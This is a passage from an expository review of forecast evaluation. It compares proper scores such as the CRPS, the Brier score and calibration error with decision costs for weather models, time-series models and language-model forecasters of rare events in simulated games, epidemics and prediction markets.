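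Raeth and Ludwig explain that a decision depends on a forecast's accuracy only near the point where the best action changes. A farmer with θ = −4 °C needs accurate probabilities of severe cold, while the CRPS adds up errors over all temperatures. The wind task uses almost the whole range of wind speeds and penalizes errors at a similar rate throughout, which they suggest is why its results stayed closer to the CRPS. They also doubt that a general warm or cold bias caused the differences in the frost results, because they found no such bias 10 to 15 days ahead and the differences remained when both kinds of mistake were penalized equally.

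The gaps between expected and actual cost are weaker evidence than the actual costs. Raeth and Ludwig averaged the absolute gap across cases so that errors in opposite directions would not cancel. But an absolute error can reward a forecaster for saying "never". Suppose an event has a 10% chance, C = 30 and L = 100. The user does not protect whether the forecast is 10% or 0%. With the correct forecast, the user expects to lose 10 and actually loses 0 or 100, so the average gap is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90, or 18. With a forecast of 0%, the average gap is 10. Actual cost avoids this problem because it is a proper score.

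The study also has more general limits. Raeth and Ludwig invented the cost functions because they found no published ones for such decisions. The largest percentages come from many combinations of θ and r in a single year, so chance may account for part of them. Raeth and Ludwig also checked the physics-based ensemble against ECMWF's analysis and ArchesWeatherGen against ERA5, so the two ensembles did not face exactly the same frosts. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the choice of reference data can matter a great deal. Two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen had a better temperature CRPS than the physics-based ensemble when they checked both against ERA5, but a 58% worse one against the analysis. The effect is probably smaller at 15 days, when forecast errors are much larger.

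### Decisions based on time-series models

Developers now also train general models on many kinds of data, such as electricity use and exchange rates, so that the models can forecast a new series without further training. Redhead, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting*, tested whether common scores identify the model that leads to the best decisions.

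Redhead and colleagues simulated two decisions based on forecasts 96 steps ahead. An investor divided money among currencies to get a high return with little variation. A cloud-computing company chose how much capacity to provide, with each missing unit costing between about 2 and 19 times as much as each spare one. They used four settings for each decision and five random seeds, which gave 20 trials per decision. They checked how often each score ranked the most useful model first, and used rank correlation to measure how closely its full ranking matched the order of usefulness. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse.

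The energy score extends the CRPS to several series, and the variogram score is based on the differences between those series. Redhead and colleagues' own score uses a signature kernel, which compares whole paths instead of separate points in time. Their "censored" version replaces paths that matter little to the decision with an average path.

| Score | Investor: best model found | Investor: rank correlation | Cloud: best model found | Cloud: rank correlation |
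|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0 of 20 | 0.55 | 0 of 20 | 0.15 |
| Energy score | 0 of 20 | 0.55 | 0 of 20 | 0.33 |
| Quantile loss | 0 of 20 | 0.20 | 20 of 20 | 0.78 |
| Variogram score | 0 of 20 | −0.26 | 20 of 20 | 0.92 |
| Signature kernel | 0 of 20 | 0.16 | 16 of 20 | 0.48 |
| Signature kernel, censored for the task | 16 of 20 | 0.85 | 20 of 20 | 0.42 |

Only the score censored for the task did well at finding the best model for both decisions. On the cloud task, however, quantile loss and the variogram score were better at ranking the other models. Redhead and colleagues say that quantile loss may not do as well on other tasks. It clearly suits this one because choosing capacity is the stock-ordering problem, whose cost is itself a quantile loss on the total load.

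The CRPS may have failed on the cloud task more because of how it was calculated than because of the score itself. Because the CRPS is twice the average quantile loss, the ratio between them should be about 2. In the cloud results averaged over four forecast lengths, the ratio is between 2.0 and 2.2 for five of the six models, but 3.1 for Chronos-2. The two scores for Chronos-2 were therefore probably not computed from equivalent versions of its forecasts. In those averages, Chronos-2 has the best quantile loss but only the fourth-best CRPS.

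The CRPS scores each series and each moment separately, so it misses errors in how they are correlated. In the storm example, an ensemble in which every run has exactly one storm gets the same CRPS as one in which a quarter of the runs have two storms and a quarter have none. A power company serving both places would need very different reserves under the two ensembles. In a simulation, Redhead and colleagues removed all correlation over time from a perfect forecast, and its CRPS did not change. The censored scores got worse by 3% to 21%, although this was within their variation between seeds.

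They also ranked the models on flagged weather events in electricity data, using the Brier score for each type of event as the standard. For tropical storms, the rank correlation with this standard was 0.23 for the CRPS and 0.86 for the score censored for high total load. For simple rain showers, quantile loss had the highest correlation, 0.62. There were only 3 to 17 events of each type.

The 20 trials for each decision also share the same data and models, so they are far from 20 independent tests. Anyone who can simulate the decision can compare the models on its actual cost, so they don't need another score as a substitute.

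### What a forecaster can promise unknown users

Most public forecasters do not know their users' costs. They can still limit how much any user loses by taking the probabilities at face value. Suppose a forecaster states P in a group of cases and the event happens in a fraction f of them. A user with threshold t = C/L makes the wrong choice only if t lies between P and f. The mistake then costs L × |f − t| per case, which cannot exceed L × |f − P|. Averaged over all groups,

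loss from miscalibration ≤ L × average of |f − P|

The average on the right is the expected calibration error. For forecaster B, it is (40 × 0.3 + 960 × 0.002) ÷ 1,000, or 0.014. Any user with L = 100 can therefore lose at most 1,400 over the 1,000 cases by trusting B's original probabilities instead of the corrected ones.

The true worst case is lower because no single user can be hurt by both of B's errors. Errors in the flagged cases hurt users with thresholds between 20% and 50%, by up to 1,200. Errors in the other cases hurt only users with thresholds below about 0.2%, by up to 200. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) uses this worst case as its measure, calibration decision loss, which is the most that any one user could gain from recalibrating the forecast, over all decisions with payoffs in a fixed range.

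Such a guarantee covers only the harm from miscalibration, and for rare events even a small calibration error can be too large. If an event has a base rate of 1%, always forecasting 0% gives a calibration error of only 0.01. With L = 100, the limit on that harm over 1,000 cases is 1,000, which equals the entire expected loss from doing nothing. A forecaster should therefore compare the calibration error with the base rate.

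### Training on the cost of the decision

A developer who knows the user's costs can also train the model on them, as Raeth and Ludwig propose for future weather models. Training could then focus on reducing the errors that change the decision, such as a wrong probability of severe frost, and ignore the rest.

Forecasts trained only on one user's costs may be useless for anything else. If that user has C = 2 and L = 100, training doesn't reward the model for distinguishing a 3% chance from a 90% one, but the user will need that distinction if the price of protection rises to 30. Adding a strictly proper score such as the CRPS to the cost rewards the model for getting every probability right, but the developer must then choose how to weight the two.

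Training is also harder because the cost changes abruptly. Developers usually improve a model through many small adjustments, but moving a forecast from 10% to 11% does not change this user's action, so most cases don't show which way to adjust the model. Redhead and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models with their censored score because its weights change gradually instead of jumping at a cutoff, but they have not yet tested this.

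## 2025 onward: language models as forecasters of rare events

Unlike a weather model, a general-purpose language model can answer questions about elections, epidemics and house prices. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 report that AI models had likely matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a set of questions about real events. Such tests mostly ask yes-or-no questions and rate the answers with the Brier score, so they are open to Taleb's objection that skill at yes-or-no questions does not establish skill at forecasting an event's size.

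### Scoring forecasts by market returns

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, which adds a second measure, the money a model's forecasts would make in a prediction market. Traders buy contracts that pay 1 if a stated outcome happens and 0 otherwise, so a price of 0.30 implies a probability of about 30%. Every model receives the same news and the latest prices, then states a probability for each contract. The study covers 1,367 events with 72,136 contracts.

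Suppose a "yes" contract costs q and a model gives the event probability p. The forecast implies that buying "yes" is profitable if p is above q, and that buying "no" is profitable if p is below q. A "yes" contract earns 1 − q if the event happens and loses q if it does not. This is the protect-or-not decision with C = q and L = 1, so the decision threshold is the market price. If a trader buys one contract in every market, ranking models by profit is the same as ranking them by avoidable cost at that threshold.

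Profit depends on which side of the price a forecast falls, while the Brier score depends on how far the forecast is from the truth. The two can therefore disagree, as in these examples with a price of 0.05:

| True chance | Forecast | Excess Brier score | Average profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5% (copies the price) | 0.0009 | 0 |
| 8% | 30% | 0.0484 | 0.03 |
| 4% | 6% | 0.0004 | −0.01 |
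| 4% | 0% | 0.0016 | 0.01 |

The excess Brier score is a forecast's expected score minus the expected score of someone who knows the true chance. In both pairs, the forecast with the worse Brier score makes more money.

Returns per dollar also give more weight to rare events. A trader who pays 0.02 for a contract with a true chance of 4% doubles their money on average, while one who pays 0.50 for a contract with a true chance of 52% gains 4%. In both cases, forecasting the true chance instead of the market price improves the expected Brier score by 0.0004. But returns on the 0.02 contracts vary so much that the average gain reaches twice its standard error only after about 380 independent contracts.

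The models see the market prices, so a model that repeated them would match the market's Brier score but earn nothing. The return therefore measures what a model adds to the information in the prices. That is the right measure for a trader, but a hospital with no market to consult would value an accurate forecast even if traders already knew as much. Yang and colleagues found that many models had small calibration errors and promising returns, although the models were slower than the markets to take in new information as an event approached.

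### Better on the Brier score, worse on the CRPS

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models can appear to forecast better or worse depending on the score used. They ranked models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many public benchmarks, and compared that ranking with the models' ranking on each score. Below, a positive rank correlation means that more capable models forecast better.

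Merrill and colleagues' first test used FreeCiv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities and fight wars. They stopped each game partway, described its state in a text report and asked for forecasts of six quantities, including each civilization's treasury and territory. Some questions were yes-or-no, such as whether a treasury would grow. Others asked for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the future value. They scored these percentile forecasts with the CRPS, which is the Brier score summed over every possible level of the outcome.

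On the yes-or-no questions, the correlation between ability and performance was +0.45. On the CRPS, it was +0.67 at the shortest horizon but −0.42 at the longest, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02. For the four quantities that often fall during a game, Merrill and colleagues also used the percentile answers to calculate the probability of exceeding the median outcome. For these same answers, the correlation was +0.50 on the Brier score and −0.51 on the CRPS, so the wording of the questions does not explain the reversal.

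They traced the problem to the 90th percentile. The correlation for that percentile's quantile loss fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation for the 10th percentile hardly changed. More capable models gave wider ranges and raised the top of the range most. When a treasury had been growing fast, these models allowed for continued growth, so their 90th percentile was far above the outcome if the treasury collapsed.

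### Testing growth that stops

To find out what kind of series causes this, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially at first and a public-health measure later cut transmission. The models saw 60 days of unlabelled numbers from the growth phase and forecast up to 210 days ahead. As a control, the researchers used series that grew linearly and then dropped. They also tried several kinds of real data, again unlabelled.

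| Data | Models | Correlation of ability with performance on the CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | 27 | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a drop | 30 | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | 30 | −0.54 |
| US house prices from 2006, 36 months ahead | 30 | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | 30 | −0.59 |
| US measles, 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | 28 | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza | 27 | +0.14 |
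| Severe influenza epidemics, 1919–1951 | 7 | +0.22 |

The control shows that a sudden drop alone does not produce the reversal. But Merrill and colleagues did not test continued exponential growth, where bold extrapolation would presumably have done well. Every simulated epidemic received the public-health measure, and the researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the trend had broken. Selecting cases by outcome usually rewards forecasters who exaggerate, but here it penalizes anyone who gave continued growth its proper probability. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that these three datasets cannot show how often models would fail in use.

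The measles data are better evidence because they were not restricted to severe outbreaks. They cover 1,339 combinations of state and season from before the vaccine, and the models received 12 weeks of case counts from the start of each rise. The correlation was +0.64 at two weeks ahead and about −0.4 at 16 to 20 weeks. Some selection remains, since Lee and colleagues note that the task leaves out very small outbreaks and uses the whole season's data to choose a starting point before the peak. The result also depends on which models are included, as the 16-week correlation shrinks from −0.40 to −0.20 without the three Mistral models.

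Merrill and colleagues then computed the Brier score for measles at nine case counts, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the outcomes. At 16 weeks, more capable models did better at all nine, with correlations between +0.28 and +0.55. Since the CRPS is a sum of Brier scores, its negative correlation must come mainly from case counts above that range, which few outbreaks reached. If an outbreak stays below such a count, a forecast that gave a 10% chance of exceeding it adds only 0.01 to the Brier score. But if a forecast gives at least a 10% chance of exceeding each count up to 50,000 and the outcome is 500 cases, those penalties add up to at least 495.

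The researchers had named fast growth as the cause before they tested influenza, and they take the absence of a reversal there as support. Even the severe influenza epidemics overshot much less than the worst measles outbreaks. The recent influenza data make a correlation as negative as −0.4 unlikely, but with only seven models, the historical data add little.

Telling the models what the data measured helped in some cases. Naming the country and start date raised the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For measles, telling 23 models in one sentence that the series tracked a communicable disease raised the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the country made no difference for hyperinflation, although four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked directly about the 12 episodes. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6's response included the possibility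 that a currency reform might stabilize prices, but its forecast still followed the trend, and the median was about seven million times too high.

Since general ability goes along with many other differences between models, Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of Llama 3.1. They used two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The median CRPS on 100 simulated epidemics, 210 days ahead, was:

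| | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 190 | 230 |
| 405 billion parameters | 680 | 23,000 |

Both size and further training made the forecasts worse, and together they did much more damage than either alone. For the large assistant model, the average was about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ even without the highest and lowest tenth of cases. The largest simulated population was one million, so anyone who knew what the numbers represented could have rejected such forecasts immediately.

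### Which users each score represents

Neither score is simply the correct one. A Brier score for "more than 1,000 cases" suits a hospital deciding whether to open an emergency ward of fixed size. The hospital cares about the probability of passing 1,000, and it makes no difference to the ward whether the forecast's 90th percentile is 2,000 cases or two billion. (Like any Brier score, this one also averages evenly over all values of C/L.)

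The CRPS suits users whose spending rises in proportion to the forecast. Suppose a missing vaccine dose costs an agency nine times as much as a spare one. Under the stock-ordering rule, the agency should order the 90th percentile of its forecast. If that is 50,000 doses and only 500 people need one, it wastes 49,500. A real agency has a budget and knows how many people live in the area, so it would never order two billion doses, even if that were the 90th percentile. The CRPS has no such limit unless the evaluator adds one, for instance by giving zero weight to levels above the population.

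Merrill and colleagues recommend scoring the tail with the CRPS, the logarithmic score, or Brier scores at several high levels. Their measles results show that the Brier scores would need to include levels above the 90th percentile of outcomes to detect the overshooting. Scoring the tail would help the agency but could mislead the hospital, which would do better to follow the more capable models.

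A user with C = 2 and L = 100 gets little help from either version of the test. This user acts when the probability reaches 2% and so needs to know the 98th percentile, but the models' forecasts included no percentile above the 90th.

### Replaying a simulated city

Lee and colleagues used simulations to test forecasts of small probabilities. A real-world question has only one outcome, so a 1% forecast can look good or bad by luck. A simulation can be rerun from the same point with different random numbers. They ran each simulation 1,000 times and took the share of runs in which an event happened as its true probability, q.

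This removes most of the luck. When q is known, one question is enough to show that 1% is right and 0.1% is wrong, while the Brier score with single outcomes takes roughly 2,000. But an event with a true probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of never happening in 1,000 runs, and Lee and colleagues left events that never happened out of their rare-event set.

For rare events, they used Micropolis, the open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. They ran 15 cities without a mayor, paused each at two points and asked about the next 3, 5, 7 and 10 game years. The questions included whether there would be a nuclear meltdown or at least two earthquakes. Of the 3,000 questions, 940 had a q above 0 and no higher than 5%. Each of 24 language models answered these along with the rest.

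Squared error hardly distinguishes forecasts this small, so Lee and colleagues used the logarithmic score, in bits, minus the score of a forecaster who knows q:

excess bits = q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂[(1 − q)/(1 − f)]

Here f is the forecast. If q is 1.5%, a forecast of 5% has an excess of 0.025 bits and a forecast of 20% has an excess of 0.24 bits.

All 24 models overestimated. Their average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, while the average q was 1.5%. The comparison with trivial forecasts was:

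| Forecast | Excess bits | Models that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 0.035 | 0 of 24 |
| Best model (GPT-5.5) | 0.048 | – |
| Base rate for the same question in other cities | 0.124 | 16 of 24 |
| Worst model (Qwen3.5-Flash) | 0.599 | – |

The constant 5% is an unfair baseline because it uses the rule that defined the set. Every q is between 0 and 5%, so a forecast of 5% is off by at most 5 percentage points. The models' forecasts were made without information about which questions were in the set. The base rate didn't use this information either, and two-thirds of the models beat it. More capable models overestimated less, and the correlation between ability and performance on the rare events was +0.75.

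The overestimates would matter most to users whose protection is fairly expensive. When q is 1.5%, a user with C = 2 and L = 100 who protects because of an inflated forecast pays 2 to avoid an expected loss of 1.5, a net cost of 0.5. With C = 10, a forecast of 15% would lead the user to pay 10 to avoid the same expected loss, a net cost of 8.5.

### Selecting questions by their true probability

Selecting questions by q avoids the forecaster's dilemma, which arises when an evaluator selects them by outcome. If the evaluator keeps only the questions with a low q before drawing any outcomes, a forecaster who knows q still gets the best possible score.

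Selection by q can still be unfair to forecasters who know less. Suppose two equally common kinds of city look identical in the report, but the chance of a meltdown is 1% in the first kind and 9% in the second. A calibrated forecaster who has only the report says 5% for both. The rare-event set includes only the first kind, so this forecaster appears to overestimate fivefold. Some of the models' overestimation may have the same cause, because they received a text report and not the full simulation state. Lee and colleagues acknowledge both this information gap and the possibility that selection by q penalizes good forecasts.

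In FreeCiv the models' probabilities barely distinguished likely events from unlikely ones, which was clearly a larger problem than a general tendency to forecast too high. Their forecasts averaged 21% on rare events, where q averaged 2%, but only 31% on middling events, where q averaged 50%. Models that forecast low on everything therefore scored well on the rare events. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first of 24 on the rare events and 22nd on the middling ones, and GPT-5 Nano ranked second and 23rd. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.70. A constant forecast of 2% would have beaten every model on the rare events.

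Eight models also overestimated rare events more when they received Micropolis questions one at a time, by an average of 15 percentage points, compared with 7 when they received 50 together. The prompt used 0.65 and 0.03 as example answers, and GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 to about a quarter of the single questions. Leaving out all the 0.65 answers reduced the average excess for single questions from 0.241 to 0.208 bits, so copying the example can explain only part of the difference.

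### Whether the upper percentiles are too high or too low

The two studies seem to contradict each other about numerical forecasts. Merrill and colleagues blame upper percentiles that are too high, while Lee and colleagues report upper percentiles that are too low. Both findings are based partly on the same measles data.

Lee and colleagues counted how often the outcome exceeded the 75th percentile of the forecast, which should happen in at most 25% of cases. It happened in 82% of cases for measles at 20 weeks and in 56% for FreeCiv at the longest horizon. Similarly, in an appendix by Merrill and colleagues, only 21% of measles outcomes at 16 weeks were below the forecast's 90th percentile, when 90% should have been. More capable models came closer to the correct share.

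The quantile loss also depends on how far each forecast missed. In an invented example, eight outbreaks have 1,000 cases each and two have 500 each. At the 90th percentile, each case of overshoot adds 0.1 to the loss and each case of undershoot adds 0.9.

| | Bold model | Timid model |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile in the eight large outbreaks | 600 | 300 |
| 90th percentile in the two small outbreaks | 50,000 | 300 |
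| Outcomes below the 90th percentile | 20% | 0% |
| Loss from the large outbreaks | 2,880 | 5,040 |
| Loss from the small outbreaks | 9,900 | 360 |
| Total loss | 12,780 | 5,400 |

The bold model's forecasts are too low in eight out of ten outbreaks, but most of its loss comes from the two in which they are far too high. It is better calibrated than the timid model but has more than twice the loss. If a user who knew the population size capped every forecast at 5,000, the bold model's total loss would fall to 3,780 and it would be the better choice.

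The percentiles are therefore too low in most cases and much too high in a few. Merrill and colleagues give a slightly different explanation, saying that the overshoots occur in the more common, routine cases. But their own figures for measles imply that overshoots of the 90th percentile were a minority.

The two studies' results differ on whether more capable models forecast better. In the later study, Lee and colleagues found that more capable models did better on the CRPS-based score in all three simulations, with correlations of +0.59 in FreeCiv, +0.82 in Micropolis and +0.75 in a simulated epidemic. They divided each error by a typical size for that quantity, but this alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because Merrill and colleagues still found a correlation of −0.49 in FreeCiv after a similar adjustment. The later FreeCiv test also had different questions, newer models and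 1,000 replays instead of a single outcome.

The difference is more obvious for the epidemics. The prompts in the later report described a disease in a region of 5,000 people and gave its rate of spread. When Lee and colleagues also announced a vaccination campaign, the correlation was still +0.67. The earlier models had only a column of rising numbers, with no warning that anything would interrupt the growth.

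However, a more capable model is not necessarily a good forecaster. In the epidemic without vaccination, standard equations for the spread of disease, using only numbers from the report, outscored 17 of the 24 models. In FreeCiv, adding the typical change in other games to the current value gave an average error of 0.070, compared with 0.402 for the best model.

### Consistency and training

A forecaster's probabilities should also be consistent with one another. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency. A trader who bought a contract on each party at those prices would spend 1.20 and get back at most 1, whoever won.

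Lee and colleagues tested a related kind of consistency by asking models each FreeCiv question twice and revealing a fact in between, such as that a civilization had lost three cities. They compared the second answer with how often the event happened in replays where the fact was true. When the fact should have moved the probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, and only 7 of the 24 models had a better average score after learning the fact. Scores worsened most when the fact concerned the same quantity as the question.

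As a control, the researchers told the models that there was no new information and asked again. Forecasts changed by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 18.7 after real news on the same questions. More capable models changed less. Even small changes like these can cost a trader money. The trader might buy a contract at 0.20 and sell it at 0.15 with no reason for either price.

Lee and colleagues suggest using replays to train models as well as to test them. When forecasts are scored against a single outcome, a 1% event fails to happen 99 times out of 100, and each time the training rewards a forecast of 0% over the correct one. Scoring against q would reward the correct forecast every time. The choice of score would still matter, because the Brier score would barely penalize a model for confusing 0.1% with 1%. Nobody has yet shown that skill learned in these simulations carries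 over to real events.
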